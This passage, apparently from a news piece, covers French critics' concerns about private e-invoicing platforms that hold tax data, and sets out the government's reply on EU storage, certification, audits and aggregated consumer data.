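French critics worry more about the private platforms that carry the data. Allemand asked how many have owners outside the EU, whose governments might demand access. According to the reply to Jacques, platforms must store the data in the EU, hold a security certificate and undergo yearly independent audits, and one central portal would have been a more attractive target for hackers. For sales to consumers, the platforms send the tax authority only aggregated data, without personal details. These safeguards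 mainly protect the data from outsiders, so they don't resolve a business owner's objection to the tax authority having it.
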